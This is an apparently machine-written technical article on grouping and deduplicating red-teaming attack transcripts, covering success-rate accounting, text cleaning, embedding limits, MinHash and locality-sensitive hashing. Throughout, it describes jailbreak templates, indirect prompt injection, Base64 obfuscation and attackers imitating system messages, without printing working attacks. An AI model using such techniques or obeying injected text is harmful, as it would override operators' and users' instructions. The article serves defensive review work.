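# Clustering and near-duplicate detection for large collections of attack transcripts

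## What attack transcripts are and why reviewers group them

Red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI model on purpose to find out where it fails. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes it as probing a language model for harmful outputs, by hand or by machine, and then updating the model to avoid them. The attackers may be staff of the company that built the model, hired crowdworkers, contestants competing for prize money or other AI models. An attack transcript records one attempt to make a model break its rules. It contains the attacker's messages, the model's replies and any tool calls, which are commands the model issues to act outside the conversation, such as sending an email or running code. The files usually hold other data too. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists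 timestamps, token counts, error codes and, for some models, the written reasoning that came before the answer.

Large exercises now produce hundreds of thousands of transcripts, many of them copies or slight variants of one another. Near-duplicate detection and clustering let a small team of reviewers find out what such a collection contains.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and success rates

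Most of the attacks in these transcripts are jailbreaks or prompt injections. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) distinguish the two in *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct prompt injections. A jailbreak targets the model's own safety training to obtain content that the model learned to refuse. A prompt injection adds the attacker's text to what the model reads and overrides the instructions given by an application or a user. It works because models do not reliably separate instructions they should trust from text they should only read. The injection is direct when the attacker types it into the chat and indirect when the attacker plants it in an email, web page or file that the model later opens. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls indirect injection "agent hijacking" in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

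Jailbreaks and injections overlap, but an attack can be one without being the other. For example, a message that makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the shop's rules. A forbidden request sent to a model with no application around it can be a jailbreak, but it isn't an injection because there are no application instructions to override. Attacks of both kinds often combine a reusable wrapper, called the template, with a particular request, called the payload. An attack's technique is how it tries to persuade or trick the model, and its harm topic is the forbidden thing it asks for.

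The usual summary of a red-teaming exercise is the attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have succeeded. This rate depends heavily on the judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 model responses, half from each of two models, and got success rates between 1.9% and 7.7%. One human annotator's labels gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. All eight evaluators agreed on all but 112 of the responses.

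The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which participants could try an attack on a model and see the response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. There were 271,588 tries, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by tries, which gives a rate of 3.2% across all models. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8%.

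Copies also distort the success rate. Suppose that 10 of 100 attempts succeed, and that 8 of those 10 are the same message, while all the other attempts differ. The success rate is 10%. Removing the seven surplus copies leaves 3 successes in 93 attempts, or 3.2%. Both figures are correct, but the first counts every attempt and the second counts each distinct message once, so readers need to know which one is reported.

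### How large the collections are

The dataset that Ganguli and colleagues released in 2022 holds 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers, and it was then an order of magnitude larger than a similar public one. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that a month-long competition in the spring of 2025 drew about 1.8 million attempts from almost 2,000 participants, and over 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe had 464 participants and about 272,000 attempts, even after the organisers removed exact repeats. That competition has since become a series, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between the end of 2025 and August 2026. Researchers also merge collections. Damianakis and Psounis combined twenty public datasets with 868,374 records into a corpus of 444,498 distinct attack instructions, so nearly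 half of the original records were exact copies.

One person reading 272,000 transcripts at two minutes each would need about 9,000 hours, or four and a half years of full-time work. Dubois and colleagues call reading everything impractical at this scale and recommend sampling, with extra weight on rare but important categories. This advice is sensible, but following it requires already knowing which categories exist. The most widely transferable family of attacks that Dziemian and colleagues found has 63 members, and a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from the whole competition would miss a family of that size about four times in five.

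The repetition comes partly from how attackers are rewarded. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their crowdworkers per set of five conversations, and some workers reused a sentence template, changing only the words in the blanks. About 80% of the attacks came from about 50 people. The 2025 competition awarded some of its prizes for the highest number of successful attacks, which also made it worthwhile to reuse a template that worked. Automation can produce far more repetition. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) assembles jailbreaks from 67 reusable parts, which allow more than 100 million combinations, and corrects for redundant candidates when estimating the cost of finding a working jailbreak. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained specifically to attack other models, and such a model can keep producing variants for as long as someone pays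 for the computing.

### Two jobs

Reviewers want software to do two things that are easily confused. Near-duplicate detection shortens the list of transcripts so that people don't read the same thing twice. Ideally, each transcript left on the list has a count of the ones it replaced. Clustering groups the transcripts to show what kinds of attack are present, and it need not shorten the list.

Mistakes in removing duplicates are also more serious than mistakes in clustering. If a program wrongly treats two transcripts as duplicates, it hides one of them, and probably nobody will look at that one again. If it puts a transcript in the wrong cluster, a reviewer who opens the cluster can still notice that the transcript does not belong. Clustering can therefore use a looser standard of similarity than duplicate removal.

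Ganguli and colleagues provide a good example of how clustering is useful. They found a group of 916 attacks that tried to extract personal information, and they wrote a filter to remove such information from the data before publishing it. A reviewer reading a few hundred transcripts at random could not have determined the group's size.

Removing exact copies can still leave near-duplicates that distort the results. Damianakis and Psounis removed exact copies but still left one large source, a competition on attacking email assistants, out of their main frequency counts because its near-duplicate templates would have dominated the counts. Dziemian and colleagues had the same problem when they ranked attack strategies by success. Some participants had submitted many attempts that used the same strategy, which biases the ranking, but the team left the data unchanged because it was unclear how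 to remove such duplicates.

### Five meanings of "the same attack"

That difficulty comes from deciding when two attacks are the same, a question with at least five defensible answers. Four invented transcripts, all of successful attacks, show how the answers differ.

- **A** uses a ready-made template that asks the model to play a character. The payload asks for help with fraud. The target is Model X.
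- **B** is the same message, character for character, sent to Model Y.
- **C** uses the template from A, but the payload asks for help with breaking into a computer network. The target is Model X.
- **D** uses a newly written template that also asks the model to play a character but shares no sentence with the one in A. The payload asks for help with fraud. The target is Model Y.

Suppose testers then send the payloads without any template. Model X refuses the requests from A and C, but Model Y still answers those from B and D.

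| Meaning | Two transcripts match when | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same string | the attacker's text is identical | A, B / C / D |
| Same template | the reusable wrapper is the same, whatever the payload | A, B, C / D |
| Same technique | the way of persuading or tricking the model is the same | A, B, C, D |
| Same harm topic | the forbidden thing requested is the same | A, B, D / C |
| Same underlying weakness | the attack succeeds because of the same flaw in the model | A, C / B, D |

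The collection therefore holds three attacks, two or only one, depending on the meaning. The grouping by weakness is the most surprising because it separates A from B, although their text is identical. A succeeds on Model X because of the role-play, but Model Y helps with fraud even when asked plainly, so making it resistant to role-play would not stop B or D.

Whether two transcripts are near-duplicates therefore depends on the purpose of the review. A near-duplicate is a transcript so close to another that, for a stated purpose, reviewing both adds nothing. C is a near-duplicate of A for someone compiling a catalogue of templates. But someone checking whether the replies contain usable help would not treat even B as a near-duplicate of A, because two different models wrote the replies.

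Real collections show the same spread. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered 8,414 malicious "skills", installable packages of instructions and scripts for AI agents. Removing exact copies left 7,562, and ignoring formatting differences left 7,539. Grouping by similar structure then gave 4,588 families, 45% fewer than the raw count. They use these families only to track reused material and to keep related items out of both the training and the test data at once. They don't treat a family as a type of attack or as the work of one attacker, and they are right not to, because shared structure is evidence of neither.

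In the invented example, the first three of the five meanings run from fine to coarse, but harm topic cuts across them, so one cannot produce all five groupings by starting with strings and merging upwards. Agent Security Bench, a benchmark in the corpus of Damianakis and Psounis, combines 400 requests with five wrappers. Its 2,000 items form five groups of 400 when sorted by wrapper and 400 groups of five when sorted by request. Attacks also mix techniques. The median template among the 4,663 that Damianakis and Psounis labelled from benchmarks uses three, so any method that puts each transcript into exactly one group is a simplification.

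A shared weakness is the hardest to establish because it can't be identified from the text alone. The main evidence is transfer, which is tested by running an attack that worked on one model against other models. Dziemian and colleagues tested 2,679 successful attacks this way. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, none worked on Opus. CAISI suggests that attacks which transfer widely may exploit weaknesses in instruction-following that many models share. That is plausible, but transfer is indirect evidence because one text can succeed on two models for different reasons, as the invented example shows. Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next,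 which may inflate the transfer figures.

### From raw transcripts to named groups

The work runs roughly as follows. Someone decides which part of each transcript to compare and cleans it up. A program finds exact and lightly edited copies and keeps one from each set to show reviewers. An encoder, which is a trained model, then turns each remaining text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts that are similar by the encoder's measure have embeddings that lie close together, and pairs closer than a chosen limit also count as duplicates. A clustering algorithm sorts the remaining transcripts into groups called clusters. People or language models name the clusters, reviewers look separately at the rare attacks that fit no cluster, and someone tests whether the clusters help the people who use them.

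Ganguli and colleagues used early versions of most of these steps to map attacks in 2022. They took a language model's internal activity as it processed each transcript, averaged it into one long list of numbers, and used UMAP, a method that reduces such lists to two dimensions while keeping similar lists close together where possible. Each attack became a point, coloured by the attacker's rating of its success. The researchers then read attacks from different parts of the map and labelled the clusters by hand. Some clusters were predictable, such as attempts to draw out offensive language, but there were also small, unexpected ones, including one about animal abuse and another of subtle attempts to get misinformation.

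Reviewers separately tagged a sample of 1,000 transcripts using a fixed list of 20 topics, and they often chose "Other". This supports deriving groups from the data, because a list drawn up in advance will miss things. But grouping cannot reveal types of attack that are missing from the collection. Ganguli and colleagues' own informal tests, for example, had found successful role-play attacks of a type absent from the released dataset.

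In *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues found only two earlier pieces of work on where in such a space a model fails, this map and a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues. The 2022 study grouped successful attacks with k-means, a method that assigns every item to the nearest of k centres. Kour and colleagues extended this work by clustering questions by both their similarity and the harmfulness of the model's answers, and their software proposed a name for each vulnerable region. The regions often spanned more than one predefined category of harm.

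The clusters on the 2022 map were largely harm topics. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* has a similar map of the successful attacks from the 2025 competition, along with a closer view of a single task in which every attacker sought the same forbidden purchase. With the topic held constant, the clusters corresponded roughly to attack strategies.

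## Choosing and cleaning the text to compare

Fixing the harm topic, as in that single-task map, is one way to get clusters that correspond to techniques. Another, which also works when topics vary, is to choose which part of each transcript to compare. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) describes an automated attacker that pairs a harmful request with a tactic for getting the model to comply. Using the same algorithm, the researchers separately clustered the requests and the tactics from successful attacks on one model. The requests fell into 14 groups by topic, and the tactics into 9 families, such as role-play, fictional framing and obfuscation (disguising a text so that filters miss it). The choice of text largely determines what the clusters are about, and no algorithm can recover a distinction that the text does not contain.

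### Six texts to choose from

| Text compared | What it groups together | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| First attacker message | Attacks with the same opening | Everything the attacker did later |
| All attacker messages | Attacks with the same script or template | Whether the model complied |
| Model's reply | Refusals, or answers on the same subject | How the attacker got the answer |
| Whole dialogue | Conversations on the same subject | Technique, if the replies are long |
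| Single steps of an agent run | The same action in different runs | The sequence that led to the action |
| Short summary by a model | Whatever the summary instructions ask for | Exact wording, and anything left out |

Comparing only the first message is enough for single-message attacks. It fails for attacks that start with a harmless question and escalate, because many unrelated attacks can share the same opening. Damianakis and Psounis handle multi-turn attacks by labelling each turn separately.

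The best default for finding duplicates is to compare all the attacker's messages together, because they include everything the attacker controlled without the text the model added. In an indirect injection, however, the attacker's text is outside the user's messages, so a program that extracts only the user's turns would discard the attack.

Replies are the right text to compare for finding out what harm the attacks did, but the clusters can partly reflect which model wrote each reply. When Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals by keyword, they missed clear cases because models phrase refusals differently, especially across generations. Whole dialogues have a similar problem. If an attack has six turns, with attacker messages of 60 tokens (words or parts of words) and replies of 250, the model wrote 81% of the text, so the comparison mostly reflects what the model wrote about.

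Runs by AI agents are often too long to compare whole. In one evaluation that Dubois and colleagues describe, each run could use up to 2.5 million tokens. Comparing single steps, as the system Taxi does, can reveal the same unauthorised tool call in dozens of runs. But some steps, such as opening a file, look the same in an attack and in ordinary work. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading about five turns on either side of a moment of interest, and a window of that size could also be the unit of comparison.

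A summary can describe the harm topic or the technique, depending on the instructions. Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use its models, works from summaries. The main risk is omissions, which are hard to notice. *CALLIOPE* (2026), which presents a method for grouping AI conversations without embeddings, tests clusters by asking a language model to pick the odd one out of several summaries, all but one from the same cluster. This test can show that the summaries in a cluster belong together, but not that a summary left out the decisive turn.

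*A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends deciding on the level of analysis and, where useful, isolating one type of content, such as user messages, reasoning or tool calls. A team that stores each type in its own field can use one to find duplicates and another to cluster.

### Cleaning the text, in order

Dubois and colleagues first remove empty and incomplete runs. For attack transcripts, marking incomplete runs is safer than deleting them, because a run that crashed halfway may still contain the attacker's full message, even though it is useless for computing a success rate.

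**Shared text.** The next step is to remove system prompts, task descriptions and anything else the organisers wrote. Suppose two transcripts each contain the same 900-word task description and 100 words by the attacker, with no word repeated. They share 900 of the 1,100 words found in either, a similarity of 0.82, although the two attackers used none of the same words. Removing the task description reduces the similarity to 0.

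The program should identify the text to delete from the log's record of who wrote each message, not from its appearance. Attackers often imitate system messages, role labels and tool results. Damianakis and Psounis found such imitation in 76% of the templates they sampled from LLMail-Inject, a competition on attacking email assistants. A rule that deletes everything that looks like a system message would delete part of those attacks.

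**Unicode and whitespace.** Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, can store many accented letters in two ways and also has full-width versions of ordinary Latin letters. Normalisation converts these variants to one form, and a separate rule reduces runs of spaces and line breaks to a single space. Standard normalisation does not remove invisible characters or replace Cyrillic letters that look Latin, so these need their own rules. The benefit may be small. In the collection of malicious skills by Wang and colleagues, ignoring formatting removed only 23 items beyond the exact copies. Still, cleaning the text this way has almost no downside if the original text is kept, since invisible characters may be what made an attack work.

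**Encoded text.** Some attackers hide a request in a cipher or an encoding such as Base64, which writes data using 64 plain characters. Encoding destroys the resemblance between similar texts. Base64 processes three bytes at a time, so one extra character at the start changes almost everything after it. Damianakis and Psounis had annotators decode hidden text before applying any other test, because those tests apply to the actual instruction. They found obfuscation in 5% of the benchmark templates but in 69% of the LLMail-Inject sample, where attackers faced working defences. A program can't decode all of it, because their definition of obfuscation also includes rewording and switching languages.

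The decoded text shows what the attacker asked for, but the original must remain next to it to show how the attacker hid the request. The original is also needed to correct mistakes by automatic decoders, because some ordinary words are valid Base64.

**Template and payload.** Comparing whole messages by shared words gives more weight to whichever part is longer. Messages that share a 180-word template look alike even if their 20-word payloads request different things. A long shared payload likewise hides differences between templates. Replacing each payload with a fixed placeholder leaves only the template to compare, and the payloads can go in a separate field.

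Replacing payloads with a placeholder is easy when testers combined a known list of payloads with a known list of templates, since a program can search for each payload. It is much harder when people wrote their attacks freely. The placeholder also leaves the rest of the text unchanged. In Agent Security Bench, the template still names a tool, and each of the 400 tool names belongs to exactly one request, so the request remains identifiable. Damianakis and Psounis therefore excluded that benchmark when they repeated their test of whether clusters match techniques.

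### PICorpus as a worked case

The merged collection of Damianakis and Psounis, called PICorpus, shows how these decisions affect the counts. They surveyed public datasets released between January 2022 and May 2026 and kept those that were downloadable, had some form of attack label and carried the MIT licence, which permits redistribution. Twenty qualified. They converted every record to one format with ten fields:

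- an identifier, the source dataset and the source's own technique label
- whether a person or an algorithm wrote the attack, whether it is direct or indirect, and the environment it targets
- the template, the task instruction and the whole instruction, plus a flag for records that have only the whole instruction

To find duplicates, they compared the template where a record already had one and the whole instruction otherwise. Matches had to be byte-for-byte exact, with no normalisation of Unicode or whitespace, so two copies that differ by one space count as two attacks. When several records matched, they kept the one whose source came first in a fixed order, which placed curated and human-written datasets ahead of large automated and competition datasets. This preserves the copy with the most informative origin.

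Two sources account for about 95% of the 423,876 records removed. One competition shrank from 131,637 submissions to 47,682, and the TaskTracker family of datasets shrank from 321,888 rows to 4,190. Records with the same wrapper but different payloads counted as duplicates when the comparison used templates, so a team studying harm topics would lose payloads it needed.

Only 4,182 of the 444,498 remaining records had a separate template at that stage. A second pass, with rules for each dataset, raised the number of distinct templates to 63,529, of which 58,866 came from LLMail-Inject. It also found templates in sources that had seemed to have none, such as InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The largest source, two games by the security company Lakera with 221,900 distinct submissions, yielded no templates, and many submissions to one of those games aren't attacks. Template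 extraction works well for benchmarks, but for freely written attacks a team should expect to compare whole messages instead.

### What encoders cut off

Cleaned text may still be too long for the encoder. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) warns that embedding models cut off any text beyond their maximum input length. For all-mpnet-base-v2, a widely used open encoder, the limit is 384 tokens, which Tom Aarsen of the organisation that publishes it confirmed in paulmoonraker's Hugging Face thread *max model size / max seq length*. Users can raise the limit to 512, but Aarsen expects worse results because the encoder was trained only on texts of up to 384 tokens. One participant in the thread found the limit set to 512 without having changed it, so the setting is worth checking.

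Newer encoders accept much longer inputs. Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026) has a documented maximum input of 32,768 tokens, about 85 times as many, and a separate mode for clustering.

The shorter limit cuts off most of the six-turn attack. The first exchange takes 310 tokens and the attacker's second message another 60, which leaves room for 14 tokens of the second reply. The sixth message begins at token 1,551, so the encoder never processes it, even if it contains the decisive request. Two attacks that share their first two exchanges and then diverge completely get identical embeddings, with a cosine similarity of 1, and a program looking for duplicates would discard one of them. Attacks with the same decisive message may also look unrelated because their openings differ.

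Comparing only the attacker's messages solves the problem here because all six together take 360 tokens, but a longer attack would not fit. Before embedding the texts, a team should count the tokens in each one and record which exceed the limit.

### Position bias

A longer limit lets the encoder process the end of the text, but the end may still have little influence on the embedding. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) compared embeddings of whole passages with embeddings of their beginning, middle and end. On 10,000 web passages averaging 339 words, all six encoders placed the whole passage closest to its beginning. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the cosine similarity to the whole passage was 0.90 for the beginning, 0.74 for the middle and 0.78 for the end.

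This alone does not prove a bias, because writers often put the main point first and a good encoder might produce the same pattern. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues, 2026) ruled out that explanation by joining three to six Wikipedia articles into one text and embedding it with the articles in every possible order. With both encoders tested, an article had the most influence when it came first, whatever its content. The second and third positions usually had the least. In mixed-language texts, English articles had more influence than their position would suggest.

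This experiment is the most relevant of those on position because a multi-turn attack is also a series of separate segments. It suggests that attacks with similar openings will cluster together even when the encoder can process every turn. Attackers who switch languages midway add a second distortion.

The size of the bias varies greatly between encoders. *PosIR* (Zeng, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how well ten encoders retrieve a document when the relevant passage is at different positions. Its bias measure is 1 minus the ratio of the worst score to the best across 20 positions, so 0 means no bias. The average was 0.18 for documents of up to 512 tokens and 0.41 for those between about 1,500 and 2,000. Between those lengths, the bias of llama-embed-nemotron-8b rose only from 0.14 to 0.22, while that of NV-Embed-v2 rose from 0.19 to 0.81. In English, NV-Embed-v2 favoured the end of the document.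 It had looked fairly robust on the shorter passages of *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap*, so a test on short texts is a poor guide to bias on long ones. *PosIR* found no clear link between the bias and a model's size or design.

A team can easily test its own encoder by reordering the turns in some transcripts and embedding them again. If the embeddings change a lot, position affects them more than it should.

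### Chunking and summarising

One remedy is to split the text into chunks, embed each one and average the embeddings. Lyu, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) on searches for a short passage hidden in a long document. For documents of more than 4,000 tokens, averaging the embeddings of 1,024-token chunks from their best encoder raised the share of searches that ranked the right document first from 30% to 90% in one test and from 23% to 74% in another.

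Chunk size made a large difference to the average score across all tasks, which was 63 for whole documents, 82 for chunks of 1,024 tokens and 61 for chunks of 128. Overlapping the chunks by 256 tokens lowered the score to 71. Ends of turns are natural places to split a dialogue, but these results suggest joining several short turns into each chunk.

Averaging also has a cost, which a little algebra makes visible. Scale every chunk embedding to length 1, and let ū and v̄ be the averages for two transcripts with m and n chunks. Then

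ū · v̄ = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ · vⱼ

The dot product of the average chunk embeddings equals the average similarity over all pairs of chunks. *Toward General Semantic Chunking* (2026) uses the same relation to replace many stored chunk embeddings with one vector and one number.

Suppose that two transcripts have six chunks each and share only the decisive one. The shared chunk has a similarity of 1 with its copy, and any two different chunks have a similarity of 0.2. The cosine similarity of the two averages is then 0.67, compared with 0.60 if no chunk were shared. Lyu and colleagues measured search ranking, where this small difference can be enough to place one document above another. It would rarely decide whether two transcripts count as duplicates or belong in one cluster.

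Best-match comparison takes the highest similarity between any chunk of one transcript and any chunk of the other. In the example, it gives 1 with the shared chunk and 0.2 without it, so it finds the decisive turn wherever it occurs. Lyu and colleagues use the best-matching chunk only to measure how much dilution a single embedding causes, not as a competing method.

Best match is too lenient to identify duplicates on its own, because one leftover sentence of task text or one standard refusal can make two unrelated transcripts match perfectly. It also needs 36 comparisons for this pair instead of one, and it doesn't produce the single embedding per transcript that methods such as k-means require. It works better for finding candidate pairs, which a stricter comparison can then check. One such comparison finds the best match in the other transcript for every chunk of each transcript and averages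 the scores, so a single shared chunk is not enough to mark the pair as duplicates.

Summarising transcripts first keeps the text within the encoder's length limit. It can also make the decisive turn more prominent, if the summarising model recognises it. But two attacks with different wording can get nearly the same summary, so summaries are useful for clustering but dangerous for removing duplicates. The summariser also has to process text written to manipulate models. Damianakis and Psounis faced this risk when they used a language model to label their templates, and they instructed it to treat every record strictly as data. That precaution is necessary, but a prompt injection can defeat it.

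All of these experiments used web pages, encyclopaedia articles or retrieval benchmarks, and most measured how well a short query finds a long document. They show that position and length matter, but the effects may differ in size for attack transcripts. A reasonable approach is to embed the attacker's messages whole if they fit comfortably, average large chunks if they don't, and use summaries when grouping by technique or topic.

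### Metadata to keep

Six facts should stay with every record, in fields separate from the text. A timestamp inside the text would make otherwise identical messages differ.

- **Attacker:** shows whether a cluster reflects a common technique or one person's habit.
- **Target model:** allows reviewers to see which attacks transfer.
- **Scenario:** identifies the shared task text to remove and reveals clusters that merely reproduce the list of tasks.
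- **Time:** shows which copy came first and how an attacker adapted.
- **Outcome:** should include the name of the judge, since judges disagree.
- **Language:** helps to detect clusters that formed because of language and not technique.

The ten fields in PICorpus include the environment but not the attacker, target model, time or language, so nobody can tell from them how many people used a given template. That is acceptable in a corpus for studying how attacks are written, and Damianakis and Psounis refer researchers to the original datasets for evaluations. A team working with its own transcripts can preserve this information by keeping the metadata of every copy, including copies that reviewers never see.

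## Finding exact copies and copies with small edits

The simplest way to find exact copies is hashing. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, and identical texts always get the same hash. A program computes one hash per transcript and groups the transcripts whose hashes are equal. Changing one character gives a different hash, so this method misses copies with even small edits.

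Two common hash functions are MD5 and SHA-256. With MD5, the chance of even one accidental match among 272,000 different texts is about 1 in 10²⁸. But people can deliberately construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, so SHA-256 is the safer choice for texts that attackers wrote.

One extra space also changes the hash, which is why normalisation comes first. *CMASS* (2026), a test suite for AI search agents, lists the 20 largest groups of identical documents in a web corpus. Two of those groups have the same visible text and differ by a single byte of whitespace. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept their normalisation mild. Before hashing, they unified line endings and removed surplus blank lines and trailing spaces, but left capitals, punctuation and code alone. This found 23 extra copies, 21 of them only when they compared texts from different source datasets. Normalisation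 therefore seems most useful for merged collections, where formatting differs between sources.

### Which transcripts to compare

Dziemian and colleagues treated two attacks as duplicates only if they had the same MD5 hash, target model and behaviour (the scenario and its harmful goal). They calculated success rates from the 271,588 attempts left after removing duplicates, so the same message sent to two models still counts twice.

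The scope of the comparison can change the count enormously. Suppose an attacker sends one message twice to each of 13 models in each of four scenarios, which makes 104 records:

| Records compared | Records left |
|---|---|
| Same model and same scenario | 52 |
| Same model | 13 |
| Same scenario | 4 |
| Whole collection | 1 |

To measure success rates, messages should be compared only within each pair of model and scenario, because a global comparison would keep a repeated message for one model and drop it for the other twelve. A global comparison is better for listing distinct attacks. Repeats within a pair are also informative, since models don't always respond to the same message in the same way. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. A program that removes repeats should therefore store how often each message was tried and how often it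 succeeded.

Wang and colleagues removed 852 exact copies by comparing skills across all 11 of their sources. Comparing only within each source would have removed 671. The wider comparison also found 34 texts that were labelled malicious in one source and benign in another. The same check on attack transcripts can find identical exchanges that two judges scored differently.

### Shared fragments

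Hashing misses every copy with a changed word, and there can be many of these. In *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), exact matching flagged 5.8% of 13,197 real prompts from chatbot users as duplicates, while a method that tolerates small edits flagged 31.3%. *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that in a library of 216,938 skills for AI agents, 4.5% had the same text as another skill and 11.5% had a near-copy.

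Methods that tolerate edits usually cut each text into overlapping fragments of a fixed number of words or characters, often called shingles or n-grams. They then compare the sets of fragments A and B by their Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of distinct fragments they share, divided by the number of distinct fragments found in either. For example, "The meeting moved to Tuesday at noon" has five three-word fragments, and so does the same sentence with "Thursday" in place of "Tuesday". Both contain "The meeting moved" and "meeting moved to", while the other three fragments in each sentence include the changed day. The similarity is 2 / (5 + 5 − 2) = 0.25.

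That score is low for a one-word edit. Fragments of seven characters give 22 shared out of 39, or 0.56, because the names of the two days share letters and the edit affects a smaller part of the sentence. Typos and small changes, which are common in attack texts, lower the score less with character fragments.

A single similarity threshold is much stricter for short attacks than for long ones, because the same edit changes a larger share of a short text's fragments. If each text has n distinct fragments and an edit changes k of them, the similarity is (n − k) / (n + k). Replacing one word in the middle of a 200-word message changes five of its 196 five-word fragments, for a similarity of 0.95. In a 20-word message, the same edit changes five of 16 fragments, for a similarity of 0.52.

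### MinHash

Long texts have thousands of fragments, so comparing the full sets is slow. MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997, summarises each set in a short list of numbers called a signature. A hash function assigns an effectively random number to every fragment in a text, and the program keeps only the smallest. It repeats this with other hash functions, perhaps 128 in all, and the smallest number from each function forms one entry in the signature.

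The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. Each distinct fragment that occurs in either text is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The two texts' minimums match only if that fragment occurs in both, because otherwise the text without it has a larger minimum. The chance of a match is therefore the number of shared fragments divided by the number of distinct fragments across both texts. For the two sentences about the meeting, it is 2 in 8.

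The share of matching positions in two signatures thus estimates the similarity J. The estimate's standard error is √(J(1 − J)/k) for k hash functions, or 0.035 when J is 0.8 and k is 128.

### Locality-sensitive hashing

Even with short signatures, comparing every pair of texts is slow, because the 271,588 tries in the competition form about 37 billion pairs. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids most of these comparisons. It divides each signature into b bands of r numbers and puts texts in the same bucket when all r numbers in a band match. Only texts that share a bucket are compared.

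For two texts with similarity s, one number matches with probability s, and a whole band matches with probability sʳ. All b bands fail to match with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ. The chance that the pair becomes a candidate is therefore

1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

With r = 5 and b = 20, this probability is about 0.05 for pairs with a similarity of 0.3; 0.47 for pairs at 0.5; and 0.9996 for pairs at 0.8. The program skips nearly all unrelated pairs and finds nearly all close ones.

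Published settings have similar thresholds but differ in other ways. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), on a corpus of old Polish texts, uses a threshold of 0.8 but finds only 77% of the pairs whose similarity is exactly 0.8. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), on multilingual training data, uses the same threshold but almost twice as many bands.

| Setting | r | b | Chance at 0.5 | Chance at 0.8 | Chance at 0.9 |
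|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 5 | 20 | 0.47 | 0.9996 | over 0.9999 |
| *Wieszcz-XIX* | 8 | 8 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| *Mix, MinHash, and Match* | 8 | 14 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.9996 |
| *CMASS* | 7 | 73 | 0.44 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 |

For attack transcripts, a generous setting like the one in *CMASS* makes sense if an exact check follows. An unnecessary candidate adds only one comparison, but if a near-duplicate pair never becomes a candidate, both transcripts stay on the reviewers' list. *CMASS* calculates the exact Jaccard similarity of every candidate pair. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* relies on the estimate from 112 hash functions, which would let a pair with a true similarity of 0.76 pass the 0.8 threshold about one time in six. A false match hides an attack from reviewers, so the exact check is worth the small amount of extra computation.

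The next step is to turn matching pairs into groups. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* joins all texts connected by a chain of matches and keeps one from each group. In a chain, each text resembles the next, but the first and last may have little in common. This is a risk when attackers repeatedly edit one message. Wang and colleagues grouped their skills the same way and flagged only 15 of the 4,588 families for possible chaining, but one of the 15 was the largest family, with 146 members. A simple safeguard is to hide a transcript only if it directly matches its group's representative, the transcript that reviewers will see.

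A team can add new transcripts to a collection, such as one from a series of competitions, without comparing the old ones with each other again. *PUFFER* (2026) describes a system that stores the bands of earlier releases and compares each new release with them and with itself. This works only if the fragments, the hash functions and the values of b and r stay the same. A team should report these settings with its duplicate counts, because they affect the counts.

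### Thresholds in the Beam report

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how the AI company Reflection removed repeated tasks from the last stage of training. Reflection cut each task into fragments of seven characters, used MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing to find candidate pairs, and calculated the exact Jaccard similarity of each pair. The threshold for counting a pair as duplicates was 0.95 for two training tasks and 0.80 if either task came from an evaluation.

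For texts of equal length, 0.95 means that about 2.6% of the fragments in each text are missing from the other, and 0.80 means about 11%. The lower threshold catches more of the evaluation material that may have leaked into the training data, but it also discards more tasks that only look similar. These thresholds suit training data but may not suit attack review. There too, the threshold should depend on which mistake is worse, so hiding transcripts from reviewers needs a stricter threshold than grouping them.

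Reflection used a different process for the much larger pretraining dataset. After hashing and MinHash, it compared candidates by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. It accepted some false matches for speed and sometimes skipped the final check in very repetitive groups. Skipping that check would be a mistake with attack transcripts, because the most repetitive groups are often large families built on one template, and their payloads may differ.

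### Copies that the method misses

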